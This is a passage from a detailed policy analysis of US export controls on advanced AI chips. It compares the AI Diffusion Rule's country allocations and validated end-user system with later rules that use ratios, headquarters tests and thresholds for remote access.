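- The operator must have no ties to the armed forces or military intelligence services that the EAR restricts, including through joint research. It must also have ended its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.
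- The operator must report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days.

Twice a year, the operator sends BIS an inventory of its chips. National users also send a list of current customers. BIS can inspect records on site, and an operator can lose its status in one country or worldwide for a breach. A national user may also lose its status because of its host government's actions, since either government can withdraw from the arrangement between them.

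To qualify, an operator that had installed Huawei's AI chips would have had to stop depending on them. This condition is a large part of the appeal for supporters of exemptions, because BIS can't normally tell a foreign company which Chinese equipment to buy. But it can only bargain this way with companies that would otherwise need licences. A data centre in Norway has little reason to meet conditions such as removing its windows to get permission it doesn't need. BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it, so we don't know how many would have accepted these terms.

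### American buyers in the five countries

The November 2026 exclusion for US-headquartered buyers is much simpler. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers end users as well as the companies that receive the goods, and that the exporter, reexporter or transferor does the reporting. BIS makes the exclusion conditional on those reports, so failing to file them puts the exclusion at risk.

Neither summary mentions an outside security assessment or a check on staff, so the exclusion relies on American companies' existing practices and on the US government's power over them. It also applies only in the five countries. An American cloud company can send H100s to its own site in Johor without a licence, but it still needs one to send them to its site in Abu Dhabi, under the older requirement for Country Group D:4.

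### Country or headquarters?

Under an exemption by country, the seller needs to confirm a delivery address, and the United States relies on local customs officers, police and courts to notice if the chips leave. An exemption by headquarters relies instead on the authorities where the parent company is based. If a subsidiary in Malaysia misuses its chips, US officials can fine the parent in Seattle or restrict its exports. They have far less power over a local company with no American assets. However, local staff could still steal chips from a subsidiary with an American parent.

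The AI Diffusion Rule combined the two tests. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the rule's validated end-user system depended on both the buyer's nationality and the data centre's location. The table shows how that rule and the present one differ for an order of 2,000 H100s, slightly too many for the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, by a company that is not on the Entity List and has no large Chinese customers.

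| Buyer and site | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | AIA exemption | No licence |
| Malaysian company in France | Licence, presumption of approval | No licence |
| French company in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of approval; or universal or national validated end user | Licence |
| US company in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of approval; or universal or national validated end user | No licence, but the seller reports |
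| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of approval up to the country allocation; or national validated end user | Licence |
| Chinese company in France | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, under the headquarters test |

The AI Diffusion Rule gave French and American companies in Malaysia the same terms. The new rule treats them differently, cutting the number of trusted headquarters locations from 19 to one.

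Companies can also qualify as trusted more easily. AIA required both the company and its ultimate parent to be from the group, while the new exclusion requires only a US headquarters or a US parent. A cloud company run from Texas but owned by a Singaporean parent therefore appears to qualify. If the parent were Chinese, the seller would still need a licence under the headquarters test.

### Who owns the buyer?

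The headquarters test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. It is much harder to apply when the buyer belongs to a Singapore holding company, a Chinese investor owns 45% of that holding company, and hundreds of small shareholders own the rest. The seller has to decide whether the Chinese investor is the ultimate parent, often based only on what the buyer says.

BIS tried a numerical test for a related problem, which is that companies on the Entity List can buy through subsidiaries that aren't on it. Its Affiliates Rule, published in September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a data-centre operator, the restrictions apply. If one of them sells 6 percentage points to an unlisted buyer, the restrictions no longer apply, even though the same people may still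 run the business.

The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. For now, BIS has to identify affiliates by name, as it did with the six it listed alongside Megaspeed, and a listed group can set up a new company faster than BIS can find it.

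The validated end-user guidelines used a much lower threshold, but only for disclosure. Operators had to report any stake held by a company from China, another D:5 country or Macau. An operator whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or one of the 18 allies could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. This seems better than a single cut-off, because BIS would see the 45% investor, which a 50% rule would not cover, and could ask what influence it had.

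### Can an exempt country become a transit point?

Smugglers can exploit an exemption by setting up a company in the exempt country. Sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no destination-based licence until BIS judged the risk of diversion too high, and critics can reasonably expect the same to happen with any country that BIS exempts.

Supporters can reply that Malaysia and Singapore were uncontrolled rather than exempt, so buyers there didn't have to promise anything like what AIA required. AIA also had the headquarters condition, so a Malaysian trader could not have qualified for it by opening an office in Frankfurt.

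A newly formed German company could still have used AIA, and BIS might not have seen its name until it had bought 16,000 H100s. The small-order exception, which was capped at about 1,700 H100s a year, was stricter in this respect because sellers had to send BIS every buyer's certificate. Under AIA, the same rule would have required only one email from each seller per new buyer. If BIS ever revives an exemption for allies, it should start by adding this requirement.

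### The divided single market

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the AIA list, which excluded Poland, Austria and Portugal, among others. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, publicly objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Under AIA, a German company would have needed US permission to resell its servers to a Polish one. But goods normally move between the two countries without a customs check, so there would have been none at the border to detect a sale made without permission.

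BIS had some basis for treating EU members separately. The EU has common export-control rules for sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules, and some do so better than others. The countries left out of the exemption also had other ways to get chips. Polish companies could apply for national validated end-user status, and a French company building in Poland could apply for universal status.

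These routes would have reduced the harm to Polish buyers but would not have solved the enforcement problem. If chips can move freely across 27 countries, exempting 10 of them relies in practice on controls in all 27. The United States could have exempted the whole EU and asked for assurances about its weaker members, or exempted individual companies. Morrison Foerster lists protests from partners and allies among the circumstances in which BIS gave up the rule, so the choice of countries also caused political problems.

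### An advantage for American cloud companies

In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) calls the November 2026 exclusion a carve-out for US "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. The description seems fair. A Malaysian operator may wait months for a licence while an American competitor in the same business park installs its chips. Customers who can't wait will choose the American company, and banks may prefer to finance its project.

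The security argument for this difference is only partly convincing. American cloud companies have large compliance departments and would lose a great deal by breaking the rules. They must also follow the limit on serving Chinese customers, which has no exception for US ownership. But the same could be said of a large Japanese or French operator, and the AI Diffusion Rule treated such companies as trustworthy. If the aim is only to prevent diversion, it is difficult to see why NTT should need a licence in Johor when a small American start-up does not.

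BIS could answer much of this objection by offering the exclusion to any operator outside China's reach that accepts the validated end-user duties. A Malaysian company could then earn the treatment that its American rivals get automatically. This approach would take longer to set up, because BIS would have to assess each applicant and keep checking the ones it approved. The talks with Singapore about "trusted access" are an obvious place to try it.

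## The case for a fixed allocation per country

BIS could approve twenty orders of 2,500 H100s for buyers in one country, each sensible on its own, and together they would give that country enough chips for a very large cluster. Exemptions carry a similar risk, because trusted buyers can order as many chips as they like. A country allocation caps the total across all these orders, however good each application looks.

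BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the case for its allocations rests on BIS's reasoning and on arithmetic rather than on results.

### Why limit the total?

BIS based its earlier chip controls on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help a hostile military. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, it focused on a risk that arises only with large numbers. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together, so a government that can influence where large clusters are built can also influence who trains those models. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, Heim (2025) describes the rule as using computing power as a "strategic leverage point". He lists three aims that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its key partners ahead in AI, managing security risks and letting useful technology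 spread. A quantity limit suits this mix of aims better than a ban because every capped country can still buy some chips.

The best argument for an allocation is that it still limits losses when screening fails. Suppose smugglers set up ten convincing companies in Malaysia and reviewers miss all of them. Under licensing alone, only the smugglers' money and Nvidia's stock limit how many chips they can get. With an allocation of about 50,000 H100s, the ten companies together can't get more than that through licences, even if BIS never catches anyone. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the caps "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". On his reading, the rule reduces the worldwide surplus of chips that could end up in China, rather than trying to police every data centre.

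However, the allocation limits each country separately, and smugglers can work in several. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, or about thirteen full allocations. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, supported the rule in a submission to the government and warned that delaying it would give China an opportunity to smuggle chips through third countries.

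BIS also wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries. It expected a slower spread to give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the biggest clusters appeared elsewhere. People in capped countries could still have used the most advanced models over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

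### How an allocation would have run down

Each capped country had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The cap applied to every country except Macau, those in Country Group D:5 and the 19 that qualified for the ally exception.

If the distributor in California had applied to send its 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian company in Johor, it would have had to attach a purchase order and state the order's total TPP. The purchase order had to be a firm commitment, conditional only on getting the licence. BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of approval, generally licensed no more than the quantity ordered, and added that quantity to Malaysia's running total. The order would have used 15.8 million TPP, or 2% of the allocation. The licence would normally have lasted one year instead of the usual four.

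Once a country had used its 790 million TPP, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a "policy of denial". On paper this is stricter than the presumption of denial that applies to China, because the applicant has no presumption to rebut. A company in Singapore whose order exceeded the ceiling could therefore have faced a stricter standard than a company in Shanghai placing its first order. BIS may not have intended much of a difference, since the preamble also refers to a presumption of denial for "certain large quantities" of chips.

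The allocation limited the stock of chips in each country. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, which favoured countries that had bought early. Chips also stopped counting if they left the stock through "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". That makes sense for worn-out servers but fits poorly with a rule meant to prevent smuggling. If 5,000 H100s disappeared from Malaysia and someone reported the loss, the rule would have let Malaysia import 5,000 more. The allocation was therefore better at limiting how many chips could be in a country at one time than how many could pass through it.

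The rule was also unclear about companies from allied countries building in capped countries. A French company's order for chips in Malaysia fell under both a provision that presumed approval at any quantity and one that made the order subject to Malaysia's allocation. BIS said in its published questions and answers that any computing power licensed to a company without validated end-user status would count against the host country's allocation. This suggests that the French order would at least have used part of Malaysia's allocation.

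### Small orders did not count

Under BIS's Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's allocation. The name is misleading, because "low" refers to the quantity and the exception covered even the most powerful chips on the market.

The purpose was to let harmless purchases go ahead without review. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, put the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders in this category, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Buyers had to certify that they were within their yearly limit and tell BIS when they reached it. Sellers had to submit the certificate within 30 days after a shipment,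 but they had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. They also had to sell directly to the final owner, not through a distributor.

BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by opening subsidiaries. BIS could less easily stop one person from controlling several companies that looked unrelated. Thirty buyers each using the full allowance would have received 807 million TPP in a year, slightly more than their entire country's allocation. Because the allowance renewed every January, ten buyers could have reached the same total over the three years.

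Leaving small orders out of the allocation is a serious gap in a limit meant to hold when screening fails. Counting them would close the gap, but then a hospital might be unable to buy 50 chips because a data-centre company had used up the allocation. A separate national ceiling for small orders would be better. BIS would have had the certificates needed to count these orders, although many would have arrived after the chips.

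### Larger allowances for approved operators

Operators with validated end-user status had their own allowances. For national validated end users, BIS set a limit per company in each country and raised it nearly every quarter. The table compares some of these limits with the country allocation.

| Period | Limit for one national validated end user | H100-equivalents | Country allocation as a share of that limit |
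|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 | 125% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 | 50% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 | 16% |

These figures were also limits on stock, and several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with the full amount. During 2026 each company's limit rose by 791 million TPP a quarter, as much as all the unapproved buyers in its country shared for three years.

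BIS allowed a universal validated end user to put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. An American cloud provider with 2 million H100-equivalents would therefore have to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could place up to 500,000 outside the group of 19, but no more than 140,000 in a single country such as Malaysia, so it would need at least four countries to use the full 500,000.

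A company at the 7% limit would have to own about thirteen more chips elsewhere for each one it added in Malaysia. Such ratios let American companies expand abroad while tying that expansion to growth at home. They also gave those companies far more room than local competitors had. In the example, one American company could install nearly three times as much in Malaysia as BIS would license to all unapproved Malaysian buyers combined. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the rule arguably streamlined access to chips for a small number of trusted American hyperscalers, naming Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

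Suppose that by the end of 2027 Malaysia had used its whole allocation, 20 buyers had used the small-order exception every year, and two national validated end users and this one American provider had reached their limits.

| Route | H100-equivalents in Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Licences under the country allocation | 49,900 |
| Small orders by 20 buyers over three years | 102,000 |
| Two national validated end users | 640,000 |
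| One universal validated end user | 140,000 |
| Total | About 932,000 |

The country allocation accounts for about 5% of the total. It capped what unapproved buyers could get through licences, but the rule did not cap Malaysia's total computing power. This may disappoint someone who wants to limit the spread of large clusters. It is more defensible as a way to prevent diversion, because most of the chips would belong to operators that had accepted guards, audits and inventories.

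### What governments could gain

A government could have raised its country's ceiling to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the standard amount, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described these assurances as arrangements that align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. To help start this process, an applicant that wanted more than the allocation allowed was supposed to say so and name officials in the foreign government whom BIS could contact. The list of countries with a higher ceiling was empty when BIS published the rule.

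Doubling the ceiling would have allowed a country about 50,000 more H100s, which need roughly 70 megawatts of power with cooling and networking. That would have helped a country with modest plans but would not have transformed its industry. Approval for national validated end users was worth more, because each approved company could install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents. BIS's guidelines made that status depend on an arrangement between the two governments, so a government with a promising local data-centre company had good reason to tighten its customs checks, even if it did not care about American security aims.

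A government can use chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations without setting quotas. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper described such "bespoke government-to-government deals" as one route open to the Trump administration. A published allocation gives these talks a fixed starting point. A small country knows what it can buy without signing a deal, and its neighbours can see whether it received special treatment.

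### How large is 790 million TPP?

The allocation equals about 49,900 H100s. It covers fewer of each newer chip because BIS measured it in computing power. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A country could have had about 21,900 B200s.

BIS said the allocation would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) points out that it stops the countries it covers from developing state-of-the-art models themselves. A rough calculation suggests that the limit was looser than either description implies, at least at first. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s doing useful work at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for the most advanced closed models,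 in about two months. Such a cluster would have used the country's whole allocation, but the allocation itself did not require BIS to spread the chips among several buyers.

The ceiling looks much lower when compared with the data centres of 2026. BIS set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so each limit matches the cluster size it expected a year earlier. The limits therefore imply a forecast of about 120,000 H100-equivalents for a leading cluster in early 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2026. On that forecast, a country's fixed allocation would have fallen from about 42% of one leading cluster to 16% in less than two years.

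Even this forecast now seems low. Leading developers planned single sites of about one gigawatt for 2026. If each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site of that size could power 500,000 of them. Their combined TPP would be 18 billion, or about 23 country allocations.

### A ceiling that stays still while the frontier moves

This shrinkage is a strong objection to a fixed figure. A limit that allowed a respectable national cluster in 2025 would allow only a small one by 2027. BIS's partial answer was that it wanted ambitious buyers to seek validated status, under which the limits did rise. A second CSIS analysis, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, explains that a company in a capped country that needed a lot of computing power had to work with a universal validated end user or apply for national status. On this view the shrinking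 ceiling did no harm, because it constrained only buyers that refused the security conditions.

But that answer works only if approval is realistically available, and a company whose government could not reach an arrangement with Washington had no way to get it. BIS also set no figures beyond 2027. It promised to review the allocations each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but a developer has to finance a data centre for much longer than three years. BIS could easily have written quarterly increases into the rule, as it did for validated end users. These would have kept the gap with the frontier roughly constant, and buyers could have planned around them.

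Better software also weakens the limit. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a country can do more with the same 790 million TPP. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule, and the research firm Rhodium Group argues in *Silent Saboteurs* that R1 dramatically lowered the barrier to spreading AI. Leading American companies can use the same improvements on far larger clusters, so the allocation may still preserve their lead, but it gives much less assurance that a particular dangerous capability will stay out of reach. The value of an allocation therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to stay ahead or to prevent a certain kind of model from spreading at all.

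Countries may also respond by relying less on American technology. Harithas (2025) describes a "Third Way" in which capped countries jointly develop a mid-tier set of AI technologies good enough to give them some independence. They would still have this motive if they could use American models over the internet, because a supplier can withdraw access. BIS could have reduced the motive by letting the ceiling rise, though some governments would have resented any ceiling that Washington chose.

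### One figure for India and the Solomon Islands

Every capped country had the same allocation. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could have received about one H100 for every 29,000 people, while the Solomon Islands, with about 800,000, could have received one for every 16. The countries also differed greatly as security partners. SemiAnalysis notes that the middle tier ranged from Singapore, which is allowed to buy American F-35 fighters, to Yemen.

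The allocation of 49,900 H100s was plainly too low for an economy the size of India's and far too high for the Solomon Islands. Nobody has a good commercial reason to install that many there, and they would need much more electricity than the country's grid could supply. Such an allocation would be useful mainly to someone who wanted to list the country as the destination on paper and send the chips elsewhere. Reviewers could still refuse a suspicious order, but the allocation is supposed to help when they make mistakes. With more than 100 capped countries, the ceilings totalled over 5 million H100s, so they only loosely limited worldwide losses.

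A uniform figure has a practical advantage. If BIS sets different numbers for India, Brazil and Indonesia, governments with lower numbers will ask why, and companies will lobby to raise the numbers for countries where they want to build. BIS preferred to let countries and companies qualify for more chips through assurances and validated status. The Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping country tiers but treating major partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. That would fix the most embarrassing cases without requiring BIS to calculate a number for every country.

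It would not help with the tiny markets, for which BIS could have set the ceiling at the lower of 790 million TPP and some multiple of the country's existing data-centre capacity. This seems safer than a formula based on population or national income, which are weak indicators of how many chips a country can use or how well it can guard them.

The American chip industry objected to fixed allocations altogether. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA (2025)) said that the rule imposed a "country-by-country quota system" on a vast array of mainstream computing products. BIS had claimed that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone, and it expected only about 800 extra submissions. Both could be right. Most orders may well be small enough for the LPP exception, while a few very large orders account for most of the chips and most of the industry's revenue,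 so a quota could affect a lot of sales but very few customers.

### Buying early and using up the quota

BIS set one total for three years and approved orders until it ran out, which gave buyers a reason to order early. A university that planned to buy 3,000 H100s in 2027 might find that Malaysia had no allocation left by then. It could order in 2025 and let the machines age, or wait and risk getting none. Rushing to order wastes money and leaves idle chips in warehouses, where they are easier to steal than chips in use.

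The purchase orders and one-year licences would have helped, since a company could not reserve part of the quota without committing to buy. BIS also planned to inform buyers with a public dashboard of each country's running total. This could have had the opposite effect near the end, because a trader who saw that 80% of the allocation had gone would have hurried to claim the rest. The last update listed on the dashboard page is 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the official record, so nobody learned how buyers would have reacted.

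The rule's timetable left another loophole. BIS said it would count exports from January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Until then, most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, and the regulation calculated how much of the allocation had been used by adding up licensed quantities. A buyer could reasonably have concluded that chips shipped in March would not count. A government that introduces a quota should count all shipments from the day of the announcement, because otherwise it will encourage the stockpiling it wants to prevent.

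The rule also did not limit how much of the allocation a single buyer could take. If the company in Johor had ordered 45,000 H100s in 2025, only about 4,900 would have been left for every other unapproved buyer in Malaysia until the end of 2027. Smaller companies could still have used the LPP exception, but one that needed 5,000 chips for a single cluster would have had to spread its purchases over three years. A well-funded company might also have bought more chips than it needed, to keep them from a rival.

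BIS again offered validated status as the remedy. In its example, a company's licensed purchases count against the host country's quota until the company becomes a national validated end user, after which new purchases count only against its own allowance. In that answer, BIS did not say whether the chips the company had already bought would stop counting against the country's quota. If they still counted, 45,000 H100s would remain on Malaysia's total even after the company had moved to its own, larger allowance. Limiting each unapproved buyer to, say, a quarter of the country's allocation would have been simpler, and would also have capped the damage if a buyer turned out to be a front for a smuggler.

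## Limits set by ratio, by data centre and by agreement

Since BIS dropped country allocations in May 2025, US officials have limited quantities in other ways. They tie sales to China to sales in the United States, restrict how much computing a data centre may provide to Chinese companies, and write quantities into licences for particular buyers. This avoids setting the same limit for countries as different in size as India and the Solomon Islands. But nobody can look up how many chips a country may have, and the limit on sales to China can rise with US sales without any official deciding to raise it.

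### One chip for China for every two at home

The best Nvidia chip legally on sale in China in 2025 was the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H200, with a TPP of 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, fits within the January 2026 rule's limits of 21,000 and 6,500. The newer B200, at 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts the new treatment to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. On that reading, Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just inside the limits, as it did with the H20.

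To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American shipments from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the limit is one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to American customers. If American customers have received U chips and China and Macau have received C, the exporter can apply to send up to U/2 − C more.

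Suppose American customers have received 600,000 H200s when Nvidia first applies. The ceiling for China and Macau is then 300,000 chips, or 4.7 billion TPP, six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country like Malaysia. If American customers receive another 200,000 over the following year, the ceiling rises to 400,000, and Nvidia can apply to send 100,000 more even if it has already shipped the first 300,000.

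This ceiling can rise but never fall, because past American purchases of the H200 will still count after buyers eventually switch to better chips. A limit based on each year's sales would tighten as the product aged. If American customers bought only 40,000 H200s in 2028, for example, a yearly limit would allow China 20,000 that year, whereas the cumulative limit would add 20,000 to Nvidia's unused allowance.

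Each product also has its own limit. If AMD ships 100,000 MI325X chips to American customers, it can apply to send up to 50,000 to China, regardless of how many H200s Nvidia has sent.

The case for a ratio over a fixed ceiling is that it adjusts with the market, so BIS doesn't have to forecast the market as it had to for its country allocations. A ratio also gives a company that wants to sell more in China a reason to serve American customers first.

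### What the exporter has to certify

The exporter must certify that filling a Chinese order won't delay any American customer's order for use in the United States. The certification covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a shortage of B200s could hold up a sale of H200s.

Applicants must also certify that making the chips for China will not divert factory capacity from American buyers. It is unclear what would satisfy this requirement. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes. If American customers want more Blackwell chips than TSMC can make, any new batch of H200s arguably uses capacity that could have gone to those customers. A strict reviewer could therefore refuse almost everything except H200s already in stock, while a lenient one could accept that Nvidia had booked the capacity separately. How strictly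 reviewers interpret the requirement could affect the number of chips sent to China more than the 50% limit does.

The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens customers. The chips must not go to military or military-intelligence users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List, and the buyer must not give such parties remote access.

If the buyer rents out its computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on the weights of models those customers train (the numbers a model learns in training) to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not let a forbidden party use an algorithm trained on the chips. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which seems incompatible with the restriction on passing them on. BIS could refuse applications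 that involve such developers, or it could treat publication as outside the licence's scope. The second option would let a Chinese military laboratory use a model that it could not legally have trained on the same chips.

Before shipment, the exporter needs a certificate from the independent testing laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as well as the two limits. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Disqualification suspends case-by-case review for each exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another.

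The laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must go there before they can be shipped to China. This allows the government to collect a tariff on them. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, and exempted those meant for American data centres.

### Orders, licences and deliveries

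Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Under the 50% limit, Nvidia could send 2 million only after shipping 4 million to American customers.

In the first months after American approval, the Chinese government's reluctance seems to have held back sales more than the 50% limit did. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of chips for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would allow the imports. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had licences for many customers in China and was restarting production.

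### Does the ratio limit what China can do?

The ratio arguably does more to protect American supply than to limit Chinese capability. BIS says the conditions are partly meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That goal is relative, and a country can be well behind the United States and still have enough chips to train a dangerous model. If a Chinese company put 300,000 H200s into one cluster and they did useful work at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the cluster would take about ten days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Rule had set for the most advanced closed models.

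The ratio looks better to someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead. American companies also buy newer chips, which do not count towards the Chinese ceiling. If they had 2 million B200s alongside their 600,000 H200s, the 300,000 H200s in China would have less than 6% of the American total computing power. The gap would widen as Americans bought more of the new chips, unless BIS also raised the performance limits. A later administration could do that with another final rule, so the performance limits matter at least as much as the 50% ceiling.

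### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid most of these limits by renting chips abroad. It could, for example, use B200s in a Malaysian data centre, even though Nvidia could not have shipped those chips to Shanghai. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping that summer how Chinese AI companies legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exposed the gap.

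Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a bill the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 would expand BIS's authority to cover remote access through the internet or cloud services. The bill suggests that many members of Congress doubted whether BIS already had this power. The November 2026 rule avoids relying on that power by controlling the chips rather than the service.

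The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, which already covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. But the new control is much less strict. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to buy even one H100, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. The same subsidiary can rent 700 H100s from a Malaysian operator, and the rental itself requires no licence. In its press statement, BIS describes the rule as "further aligning" the protections on remote access with those on shipments, which is fair, since the rule brings the two closer without making them equal.

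### What 760 H100s can do

The 12 million TPP threshold equals about 760 H100s but only about 200 of Nvidia's B300s, because the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic and has a TPP of roughly 60,000. Two hundred B300s fill fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them.

A cluster of 760 H100s working at 40% of its rated speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold keeps unlicensed rental far below what the most advanced models require. Companies can still do useful work below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company renting 760 H100s could repeat that training in about five months.

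BIS has announced no upper limit on what it may license above the threshold, so a licensed operator could provide ten or a hundred times that amount. The rule sets the point at which officials start reviewing a rental, and the licences they grant will determine how much computing Chinese companies get.

Supporters of this design see it as better than a country allocation because it limits the users who cause concern. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian bank's chips and chips rented to a Chinese AI developer would both have counted against Malaysia's total. The November 2026 control doesn't apply to the bank. It also covers every country, including those the AI Diffusion Rule exempted, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting chips in Norway.

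### When several sites count as one

An operator might rent 300 H100s to Chinese AI companies at each of three sites, in Johor, Singapore and Batam. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the operator has networked the sites to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole, they count as linked data centres and their combined 14.2 million TPP requires a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

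Unlinked sites are of limited use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and answer its users' questions with 14,000 chips, without a licence under this control. BIS has said it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, but counting chips by data centre restricts running them less than training them.

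### Is the threshold for each customer or for all of them?

Suppose five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s at one data centre. Each uses 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 39.5 million. The operator needs a licence if the threshold applies to the total, but not if it applies to each customer.

The published descriptions leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. In explaining the new section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The law firm Wiley also uses the singular in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But in its summary of the same rule, BIS refers to data centres that supply "companies", in the plural, as does Morrison Foerster. The word "aggregate" before "total processing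 performance" could mean adding up chips or adding up customers.

The rule's purpose gives some support to counting each customer separately, because five start-ups with 500 chips each cannot train what one company with 2,500 can. But that reading would let an operator fill a building with 76,000 H100s for 100 Chinese customers without a licence, and it would encourage a large customer to rent through several companies. A cautious operator should count its Chinese customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

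### Changes after the chips arrive

Operators also have to keep track of who owns their customers. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and a company in Hangzhou then buys the start-up, the data centre begins to serve a Chinese company without moving a chip or signing a new contract. The owner or operator would need a licence, even if it had bought the hardware second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. An operator also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content, because the control still applies to a covered American chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign server.

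BIS does not consider commercial recommender systems the same threat to national security, and the exception for them matters to Chinese online retailers and video companies. Many of these companies also develop general AI models, and the same chips can run both.

Operators of data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS may be slow because these cases are new and the operators have to apply at about the same time. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company planning to expand but less serious to one that already has all the chips it wants.

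### Sellers have set a stricter limit

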